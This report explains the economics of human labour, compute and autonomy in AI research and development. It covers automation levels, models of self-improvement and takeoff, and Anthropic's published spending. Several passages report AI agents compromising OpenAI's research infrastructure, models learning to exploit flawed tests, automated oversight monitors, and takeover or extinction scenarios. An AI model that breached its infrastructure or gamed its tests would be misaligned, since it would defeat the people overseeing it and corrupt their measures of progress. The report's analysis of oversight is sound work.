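# Economic incentives for human involvement in AI research and development

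## What do people contribute to building an AI system, and how is its autonomy measured?

AI research and development is the work of improving AI systems, from choosing research questions to training, testing and reporting. It includes research on safety and security as well as capability, which is how *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term. The best-known companies in the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build large models, which are programs that get their abilities from training on huge amounts of data instead of from rules a programmer wrote.

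For most of the field's history, people drove every step of AI development. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of this work to AI systems. Much of that share goes to agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic writes that this trend, taken far enough, leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The company has not reached that point and does not regard it as inevitable.

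People are one of several things that a developer pays for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the later of two reports with that title, lists coding agents, data, human labour and compute (computing power) as the inputs to research, and better models as the output. Research compute is the compute used for experiments and training rather than for answering customers' requests.

Human labour includes plenty of ordinary engineering, but also oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Oversight requires both, so an engineer who reads every log but has no power to halt anything does not have it.

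### One improvement, from idea to release

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a detailed list of this work in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. O*NET is a catalogue of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to study automation, but its description of a computer scientist's tasks is too vague to show which parts of AI research a machine could take over. Denain, Kwon and Ho divided the work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. They split a task further wherever they thought AI would automate two parts of it at very different times.

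In this example, a company's coding model keeps repeating its own errors, and a researcher proposes training it on its failed attempts. The idea is based on a published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) uses that technique as a yardstick for AI researchers. The steps from idea to product described below are invented but ordinary.

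Someone has to decide which problems to work on first. Deciding takes little time and almost no compute, but a poor choice wastes everything the company spends afterwards. Researchers call the judgement this requires "taste". Epoch AI's list breaks down tasks that need taste, such as choosing whether to scale up a particular training recipe, in particular detail because people disagree about them.

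Design turns the idea into an experiment. The researcher chooses what the model will see after a failed attempt, which existing method to compare against, how small a model to start with and what result would count as success. Then the team builds the training code, a collection of programming problems and the automatic tests that score the answers. Labour is the main expense in both phases, and a second pair of eyes is worth more here than it might seem. If one of the tests has a hole in it, training will reward the model for exploiting the hole, and the score will climb while the programs get no better. (Chan and colleagues count building as part of design. Nothing much hangs on it.)

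The running phase uses most of the compute. A trial on a small model might occupy a few machines for a day, while the full-scale version might occupy thousands for weeks. Epoch AI divides this phase into watching runs in progress, maintaining the computing clusters, and keeping the customer-facing service fast and stable. Watching a large run is something of a craft, and Chan and colleagues describe using rules of thumb and intervening on the fly.

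People sometimes intervene by shutting a system down. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This case involved both parts of oversight, because people found out what the agents had done and had the authority to shut the service down. Oversight does not require a person at every step, though. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that at Anthropic an automated monitor screens each agent action before it takes effect, a second system reviews the records afterwards, and people see only the highest-priority cases.

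If the small trial shows a gain, the researcher has to find out in the analysis phase whether it is real. The gain may be luck, the model may have seen the test problems during training, or it may have improved at short programs but got worse at long ones. Checking takes more labour and some compute for repeat runs, and the team often returns to design as a result.

If the gain survives, the team reports it in a memo to colleagues and to whoever controls the next big training run. Denain, Kwon and Ho suggest that AI researchers might not need to write such memos, because they could share results with one another in other ways. That would save time but weaken oversight somewhat, since a manager outside the team often has only the memo to judge the work by.

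If a memo is good, the company decides whether to put the method into its next large model, and later whether to release that model. According to OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), people still decide what to work on, which results to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Trouble at any stage can slow the whole process, as Help Net Security points out, so a team that writes its code ten times faster does not get its improvement to customers ten times sooner.

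### The automation scale

Denain, Kwon and Ho rated each task on their list from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has since used the scale to rate its own work, and the levels are now called AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Short name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | People do everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; the work goes on as before |
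| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

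The steps are easier to see in a single example. Midway through the full-scale run, the model's score on programming problems stops rising, and the task is to find out why and fix the problem.

At AL1, the researcher does the job. A chatbot might explain an obscure error message or tidy the write-up, but the researcher would finish at about the same time without it.

At AL3, the researcher gives the agent one instruction at a time, first to plot the scores by type of problem, then to repeat the last stretch of training with smaller adjustments at each step. Each task may take the agent hours. The researcher reads the results, chooses the next possible cause to check, and puts together the explanation.

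At AL4, the researcher makes a single request, asking the agent to find out why the score has flattened and propose a repair. The agent goes through the logs, tests several explanations, and returns with a diagnosis and a code change. The researcher may redirect it once along the way, and must approve the change before it enters the run.

At AL5, an agent detects the plateau, works out what needs doing, tests a repair and installs it, all without a request from anyone. People can learn of the repair by checking the log.

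The agent does nearly the same work at AL4 and AL5, but the levels differ in who starts the job and who signs it off. "Leads" in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) is the scale's word for AL4, so a person still supervises the work that Claude, Anthropic's model, is leading. Definitions of AL5 also differ. Epoch AI's wording allows "little" human involvement, while Mint's account of Anthropic's version has no human in the loop. An agent whose repairs an engineer skims once a week would meet Epoch AI's definition but probably not the one Mint describes.

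Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings quite subjective. They also warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. Each level applies to a single task, so any figure for a whole company depends on how much weight each task gets. A developer with sixty tasks at AL5 and one at AL1 still depends heavily on people if the AL1 task is choosing what to work on.

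The scale also leaves out speed. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* measures how much AI speeds up research labour. The speedup is fivefold if the AI is as useful to the company as having its employees work five times faster, when the company may spend as much on computing for the AI assistants as on salaries. Even then, research might not go five times faster, because labour is only one of its inputs. Greater autonomy does not always bring a greater speedup. A company could gain a great deal from quick AL3 tools and very little from AL5 agents that are slow or often wrong.

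### Ability, permission and product

Autonomy is how much of a task a system does without a person directing, correcting or approving it. A task can be rated AL4 either because the agent cannot finish the repair without help or because the company insists on approving every change, even though the agent could finish alone. An outsider cannot tell which reason applies.

Measuring what a system can do alone requires removing the people. Owen and Bye's test, InnovationEval, does this for a single research project. It has an agent invent a training technique and compares the resulting gain with that of a recent human technique the model has never seen. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, applies the same idea to a whole company as a thought experiment. Cotra defines AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress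 would slow by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra admits is pretty arbitrary.

A much lower milestone, which Cotra calls adequacy, is the first point at which a sector would still produce some output if every person were removed. Farming has never reached it. It has far more machinery than it had in the year 1000, but the combine harvesters would sit idle without people to operate them.

Developers decide how much a system may do alone, and they can change that decision overnight without changing the model. When tests in August 2026 indicated that OpenAI's Astra model could have advanced hacking abilities, the company imposed further restrictions, Help Net Security reports. These limited what Astra was allowed to do without reducing its abilities. Chan and colleagues accordingly say that companies should track AI systems' permissions as well as tests of what the systems can do. Users also grant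 autonomy. In a study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) measures how much autonomy they give the model separately from its success at the task.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a system inside its own company, before or without selling it. Commercial deployment is offering the system to paying customers. Many systems are used internally and later sold, but at any given moment a developer is likely to have models that nobody outside can use. Its products therefore show the minimum it can build and give little idea of how much more it can do. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company had shown test scores for unreleased models to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,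 argues that someone who looked only at released models could miss the recent acceleration altogether.

Customers may, however, give an agent more permission than the developer's own staff would, for example by letting it change files unsupervised when the staff would insist on a review.

The returns also differ, since internal deployment produces research progress and commercial deployment produces revenue. An agent's mistakes directly harm the developer in internal deployment, but usually affect the customer first in commercial deployment.

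### When another input pays

Economists say a company should keep buying more of an input as long as the extra revenue or progress from one more unit (the marginal benefit) exceeds the cost of that unit (the marginal cost).

Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year. The first one to join a project adds progress worth $3 million to the company, the second adds $1.5 million and the third $0.8 million, because the best ideas are pursued first and the researchers have to share the same computers. The company would do better to stop at two, since the third researcher loses it $200,000, even though all three together bring in $5.3 million for $3 million. The same reasoning applies to another batch of chips, another agent or another hour a person spends reading an agent's code.

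The inputs also change one another's value. A capable agent reduces what the next researcher adds if it does work the researcher would have done, but increases it if it produces many results that someone has to judge. The rule therefore implies hiring fewer researchers in the first case and more in the second.

Developers have to guess at the value of progress, because nobody knows in March what a training method will be worth in the model that goes on sale in December. Costs are also hard to measure. OpenAI values its researchers' use of coding agents at the prices that outside customers pay. Those prices fairly measure what the company gives up when it is short of machines and would otherwise have sold the capacity, but they are too high when the machines would have stood idle.

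Under this rule, a company also counts only what affects its own finances. A developer deciding whether to add another hour of review will consider the failed run or lost customer it might prevent, but has less reason to consider harm to third parties. Chan and colleagues note that a company can have the staff and tools for oversight and still forgo it because of the expense, leaving the work with less oversight than it needs.

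## Why would a company put people and compute into a system that cannot yet improve itself?

The same rule applies to spending on a system that will need people for years to come. A company can justify the spending if the system is useful, even if it contributes nothing to its own development and still cannot finish a job.

Suppose a coding agent can do nine-tenths of a repair but always fails at the last tenth. On its own, it produces nothing anyone would buy. A programmer could do the whole repair in ten hours at $150 an hour, but the customer would pay only $500 for $1,500 of work, so the repair has never been done. If the agent does its part for $20 and the programmer spends one hour finishing, the company makes $330. It can spend some of that money training the agent to do the last tenth.

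Sales pay for researchers and chips, which produce a better system that sells more. An AI developer also has a shorter loop, because the agent it sells can work on its own successor. The theory of these loops predates the agents, and most of it comes from people who were asking how suddenly AI might outgrow human control, rather than how companies set budgets. To answer that question, they had to work out who would be improving the systems and with what resources.

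### Bostrom's equation

In the best-known account, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the rate at which a system's capability rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more capable, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain takes.

Bostrom argues that most of the effort to improve an AI system comes at first from outside it, from the project's own staff and from whatever work elsewhere the project can use. He expects this outside effort to grow as the system shows promise, because researchers work harder and the project hires more of them and buys more computing power. That promise is also a company's commercial reason to invest before the system can improve itself. Later the system may reach crossover, the point after which its improvement comes mainly from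 its own work.

A small example shows how the pieces fit. Let capability, I, start at 1. People add 10 units of effort a year, the system adds I units, and recalcitrance stays at 10. Then

dI/dt = (10 + I) / 10

and the solution is I = 11e^(t/10) − 10, with t in years. Crossover comes when the system's effort equals the people's, at I = 10. That requires e^(t/10) = 20/11, so t is 10 × ln(20/11), or about 6 years.

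| Year | Capability | Gain per year | System's share of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 6 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 19.9 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 13 | 30.4 | 4.0 | 75% |

The system alone would need about 23 years (10 × ln 10) to reach a capability of 10. People working without it would need 9 years. Together they would need 6, and for most of that time the system would contribute less than the people.

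Capability grows fastest in percentage terms at the very start, when the system contributes least to its own improvement. It doubles from 1 to 2 in about ten months, while doubling from 10 to 20, just after crossover, takes four years. The yearly gain rises slowly from 1.1 at the start to 2.0 at crossover, and keeps rising slowly after that.

The company also has a reason to spend early. A unit of capability added at the start grows to 1.8 units by year 6, because the system uses it to make further improvements. People remain worth paying for even as their share of the effort falls from 91% to 50%, because they add one unit of capability a year throughout. Removing them at crossover would halve the company's rate of progress. Cotra's threshold for full automation, at which losing the technical staff slows progress by less than a quarter, is reached only when *I* passes 30, almost 13 years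 in.

### What the numbers rest on

The assumption of constant recalcitrance matters most. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote Bostrom's model in the form used above and then let recalcitrance rise with capability, as it would if developers made the easy discoveries first. Growth then becomes linear. If recalcitrance in the example is 10 + I instead of 10, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, and capability rises by exactly one unit a year. Crossover still happens, after 9 years, but growth does not speed up.

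Benthall goes further and argues that a system can improve its own predictions only so far by rewriting itself. At best, its calculations become perfectly accurate and run as fast as the hardware allows. After that, it needs better data and faster machines, which it has to get from outside. Benthall treats this as grounds for dismissing an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in capability. The argument works well against a system trying to improve in isolation, but it is much weaker when a company is buying data and machines for the system.

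Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might well fall. In one of his examples, a system combines a set of specialised problem-solvers with a general reasoner and always uses whichever answer is better. While the general reasoner is the weaker part, improving it has no visible effect. Once it overtakes the specialists, the whole system starts improving at the reasoner's pace. A company that judged its spending by results would see no return for years and might give up just before the spending began to pay off.

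Bostrom also imagines a system that learns to read with understanding and gets through the Library of Congress within weeks. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's guide to the chapter for an online reading group, asked why the system's developers would have left such an easy improvement unused until then. The history of language models supports this objection, since developers trained them on a large part of the internet long before they could run an experiment. Companies tend to have a commercial incentive to take easy gains as they appear, which makes a sudden large gain later on less likely.

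The example also assumes that a unit of the system's effort can fully replace a unit of people's effort, and it leaves out compute, which may limit both. It holds people's effort at 10 a year, although Bostrom expected that to grow. Doubling it to 20 brings the system to a capability of 10 in 3.6 years instead of 6, but crossover comes slightly later, at 6.4 years, because the system now has to match twice as much human effort. A late crossover can therefore result from a project having more resources, so it is weak evidence that the project is slow.

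More money may not buy proportionally more progress, either. Grace looked at renewable energy, where government research funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little sign of the increase in the technologies' progress curves. Grace admits that this was a quick look at charts from one industry, but it is a reason not to treat budgets as a measure of optimization power.

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Bostrom offered the equations only as illustrations and treated intelligence as a single number for simplicity. Under these assumptions, help from people brings crossover closer, but the example can't be used to predict when crossover will happen.

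### Can one project outrun everyone else?

Grace broke Bostrom's argument into ten steps and picked out as the most controversial the claim that a project making good progress with human help will either grow explosively or soon reach crossover. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, had already debated that step in a series of 2008 blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

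Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that asks a venture capitalist for millions to develop a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company might sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The pay-off would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that such a chance existed.

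The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help their makers build better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals working versions of the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had scattered. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. In his view, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and one team cannot supply them all because they build up across a large community of makers and users.

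After *Superintelligence* appeared, Hanson again argued that everyone else is also trying to innovate, and that a project gains no lead if better software helps outsiders about as much as it helps the project. Secrecy would stop others from building on its work but would also cut off the revenue the project needs to grow.

Yudkowsky's answer depends on "recursivity," the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. Engelbart's tools had little recursivity, while human brains, which did take over the world, had a great deal.

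Grace's guide gives a numerical example of this feedback. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, which speeds up Google's next improvement by the same amount, too little to notice. If Google's products helped with everything its employees did, the same 10% gain might make them nearly 10% more productive, and the feedback would become noticeable.

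The answer therefore depends on how much of a developer's own work its product can do. A search engine can do very little of it. A model that writes most of its company's code, as Anthropic reports Claude does, can do a large share, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Unlike UberTool, though, the leading developers sell what they build, partly because they need the revenue, and Hanson's objection to a closed project remains strong.

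A company can still earn a good return on a system that never outpaces the rest of the world, just as most companies earn a return without dominating every industry. Yudkowsky remarked that an UberTool Corp that talked about discounted cash flows would arouse suspicion, because people who truly believed in the company's plan would not talk that way. Today's AI developers, however, can talk about discounted cash flows sincerely.

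### Useful systems before powerful ones

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff, meaning a gradual passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He argued that someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the real thing, and that the worse version will already change the world. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

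Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train a system that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise $5 billion for a system that could merely transform the world, because the owner would then have had six months of enormous profits. Investors do not pass up profits that large, so each stage on the way to a powerful system should attract funding for its own sake.

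In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) almost line-by-line discussion of the post, Yudkowsky mainly objected that nearly having a technology often earns nearly nothing. He argued that no company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its value, and that no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with most of the same design and a tenth of the transactions. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also argued that regulation and slow institutions would keep early systems from transforming much, however clever they were. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves very little time if approval takes a year.

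Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every model useful, so the usefulness of models should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that small changes can produce a great many abilities at once, and that a developer could stumble on such a change.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about whether weaker systems can make money than the tone of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky's examples are about single companies and inventions. For whole industries, he granted that people sometimes make money on the way to the final technology if they find a niche without too much regulation, such as translation, though he added that everyone would still die. Programming has since become such a niche, so Christiano was right that useful, saleable systems would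 come well before fully autonomous ones. The four-year doubling of world output that Christiano forecast has not happened, and the rest of his forecast is still open.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about self-improvement. Christiano thought that AI mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where each neutron releases others and a tiny difference in design determines whether the chain reaction dies out or explodes. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, a thousand neutrons dwindle to nothing over 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001 more, the thousand become about 22 million.

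An AI system that cannot sustain its own improvement can still multiply the improvements people make. If each improvement leads to 0.999 further improvements, the chain eventually dies out, but only after every human improvement has produced another 999. A developer would pay a great deal for such a system. Even at 0.9, each human improvement yields nine more. A system somewhat below the threshold of one further improvement per improvement would therefore be very profitable if it stayed there long enough. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how long that would be. Christiano expects years between mediocre and great, while Yudkowsky suggested a month, or possibly an hour.

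In another exchange, Christiano claimed that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, it will at first improve at about the pace people had already set. Yudkowsky replied that beyond some high enough level progress takes off, as it did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. The worked example fits Christiano's claim, since people and AI each contribute one unit a year at crossover, but it does so because its equation is smooth, and Yudkowsky disputes that progress would be smooth.

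Neither side has much evidence about how long the transition to self-improving AI would take. Large jumps in progress are rare across technologies, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think they are more likely in AI, though it treats the question as open. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

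Automation can be gradual and still happen quickly. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson built an economic model that counts the work of systems that can do only some tasks, and found that including this work brings full automation closer. Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He put the chance that this takes less than a year at about 25%, less than three years at 50%, and less than ten years at 80%, but said the figures were not robust. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares the result to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep.

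Anthropic makes a version of the gradualist case about its own work. It supposes that Claude never learns to choose good research questions, so people keep choosing them and Claude does the rest. If choosing takes only a few per cent of the work, each researcher can direct far more of it, and Anthropic concludes that progress would still compound. This is only partly right, because the acceleration can keep compounding only if choosing gets faster too. If choosing takes 5% of the hours and everything else becomes instant, the work goes 20 times as fast, which is a huge return on a system that is not autonomous. But under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole, so the work cannot go more than 20 times as fast until choosing speeds up.

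### Automating research without an autonomous researcher

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to the single self-improving system that both sides of that quarrel tend to picture. He described AI research as a collection of tasks that a company can automate one at a time with separate services, each built for a limited job. One service might search for better training settings, another might write tests, and a third might clean data. As the services improve, so does the process that produces new ones. The technology as a whole improves recursively, and no single agent has to rewrite itself or manage the rest.

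Companies can automate research one task at a time, which suits the way they spend money. For a task on Epoch AI's list, such as testing code, a developer can compare the cost of the tool with the hours it saves. It does not need a theory of superintelligence to make that decision. Crossover could result from many such decisions, even if none of them was a decision to build an autonomous researcher.

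The weak point is the handover between tasks. If a project has sixty steps and a person spends ten minutes passing the work from each step to the next, the handovers take ten hours, however fast the services are. The developer will want to automate those too, and a system that carries work from one step to the next and decides what to do when a step fails is close to being an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* raises a related worry, that anyone who can build capable tools can probably build agents by the same methods. It quotes Drexler as insisting that the services model was never meant to dismiss concerns about agents. Drexler's argument shows that research can speed up greatly without an autonomous agent, but it doesn't show that companies would stop there.

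### Why buyers pay for autonomy

Some people concerned with safety had proposed building only tool AIs, which work out what to do and show the answer to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. An agent AI acts on the answer itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern replies that agents will win in the market, mainly because people are slow.

This argument relies on Amdahl's law. Suppose an AI system needs an hour for a task and a person needs another hour to approve the result. Removing the person doubles the speed. If the system improves until it needs only six minutes, the task takes 66 minutes with the person and 6 without, so removing the person makes the work 11 times as fast. As the system gets faster, removing the person speeds up the work by a larger factor, and Gwern argues that at some point a company will accept a system that is worse in other ways to gain that speed.

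High-frequency trading was early to reach the point where human involvement makes a system too slow to compete. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, better software could never make the firm more than twice as fast, and faster rivals would take its profits. But removing people makes failures harder to stop. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose losses mounted before anyone could work out what was wrong and step in.

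Chess went through a similar handover from people to programs, but more slowly. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program was doing most of the playing, but people still added a good deal by choosing among its suggestions, and not all of them were grandmasters. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves in advance.

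The history of chess may not carry over well to research. A chess game has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so players could find out within a few hundred games that their involvement was doing harm. A research director who picks a poor question may not find out for a year, and may never know what a better question would have earned. It is therefore harder to tell when people become a hindrance in research, and companies could easily keep them involved too long or remove them too soon.

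Gwern's second argument is that autonomy makes a system more capable. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem, so it should learn more from the same resources. It can also behave like a tool whenever acting would not help, so in principle it never has to do worse than one. If this is right, autonomy benefits a developer's own research even if no customer asks for it. But choosing training examples is a limited form of autonomy, and a company could allow it while still having staff decide whether to launch a large training run or release a product.

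The commercial argument has the same gap. Trading algorithms act without waiting for approval, but firms tightly restrict which actions they can take. Many arrangements are possible between a system that only gives advice and one that acts without restriction, and the need for speed alone gives a company reason to remove only the approvals that cause delay. Gwern concedes that law, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but maintains that the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

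*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that AI companies are already trying to make their systems into agents because it makes business sense and users want it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this may end in human extinction, but they describe the motive as an ordinary commercial one.

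## How do developers divide spending between people and compute, and can one replace the other?

Little was publicly known about how AI developers divide their spending until Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and had to publish its accounts. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter figures in an amended version a week later. OpenAI has filed confidentially, so the best public figures cover only Anthropic.

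### Where the money goes

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The other $5.3 billion covered everything else, including salaries, data contracts, advertising and sales commissions. The company spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The breakdown below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and its last two rows are estimates.

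| Compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

About two-thirds of the compute therefore goes into making better models or running existing ones inside the company. This category is broader than research compute because it includes the agents that Anthropic's staff use for any purpose.

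Spending on compute is still growing fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

Anthropic's workforce has also grown quickly, from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. But its compute spending has grown faster. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports a 170% rise in headcount over a year and a 329% rise in compute expenses for the first nine months. These figures imply compute spending of roughly $1.0 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.9 million a year later.

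Chan and colleagues recommend tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, because a rising share is a sign that AI is taking over the work. Anthropic's figures show a shift toward capital, but this would also happen if the company were simply training larger models or serving more customers, and its revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same year. Chan and colleagues suggest also considering other measures, including the number of researchers. Anthropic's total headcount is a poor measure of that because it includes sales staff, but it does show that the company kept hiring while Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code.

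Staff are expensive as well. Stock-based pay cost Anthropic $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That is about $830,000 a year for each of 5,300 employees, before any cash salary. The true average was higher because the company had fewer employees in those months. Over roughly the next two years, Anthropic will record another $26.8 billion of expense on awards already granted, or around $13 billion a year, which is about a third of what it now spends on compute.

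Developers also pay outside experts, such as doctors and programmers, to write and grade training examples, and they buy or build training environments, simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks. Neither expense appears separately among the three main costs Tom's Hardware describes: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. After compute and $1.2 billion of stock-based pay, Anthropic's 2025 accounts leave about $4.1 billion of operating expenses. That is a rough upper limit on the two expenses combined, since it also had to cover cash salaries, marketing and partners' fees. Anthropic must therefore have spent far less on data work than on compute.

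### The price of a busy chip

Compute spending is much harder to adjust than these totals suggest. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and cannot cancel most of its large contracts unless the supplier fails to deliver. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases now total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic pays a premium for extra capacity at short notice, and the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute in the third quarter helped turn an operating profit into a loss.

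Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool, and its customers want more than it can supply, so every experiment uses compute that could have served paying customers. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in $6.80 of revenue on average. The next dollar might have brought in less, since the best-paying customers are probably served already, but $6.80 is far enough above $1 that the price of a chip understates the revenue Anthropic gives up by using it for research.

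The same applies to the agents a researcher runs. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year and works 2,000 hours, or $500 an hour, and keeps ten agents running throughout the working day at $10 an hour each. The agents cost $200,000 a year, a fifth of the researcher's cost, and cover that if they save the researcher eight hours a week. Running all ten day and night would cost $876,000 a year, nearly as much as the researcher.

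These prices are invented, and they leave out the compute that the agents' experiments use. An agent that costs $10 an hour can launch a $10,000 training run in its first five minutes. Ten agents with ten plausible ideas each could use up a team's experiment budget in a morning. Cheap research labour is worth much less if every idea needs an expensive test, so a developer needs to know how well extra thinking can make up for running fewer experiments.

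### A formula for replacing one input with another

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of research, L is labour, K is compute, and a sets the weight on labour. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2, a company that minimises its costs will respond to a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute by using about 2% more compute per worker.

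When r is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements, like drivers and lorries. When r is positive, the elasticity is above 1 and they are substitutes. At r = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, L^a × K^(1 − a).

If r = −0.4, a = 0.5 and compute is fixed at 1, L^(−0.4) shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, and the formula approaches 0.5^(1/−0.4), or 2^2.5, which is about 5.7. A company that added a million excellent researchers but no chips would therefore make progress less than six times as fast as it does now. The table compares this with two other values of r.

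| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Complements (r = −0.4) | Cobb-Douglas (r = 0) | Substitutes (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | No limit | No limit |

Doubling the labour gives nearly the same result in every column, but multiplying it by a thousand gives results that differ more than fiftyfold. A company that has only ever doubled its staff would therefore have trouble telling which column describes it.

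The value of one more researcher also differs greatly between the columns. Suppose agents do the same work as people and raise total labour from 1 to 10. With complements, an additional researcher adds 14% as much as before, falling to 1% at 100 units of labour. With substitutes, the figures are 66% and 55%. If the researcher's pay stayed the same, the company would keep hiring for much longer with substitutes.

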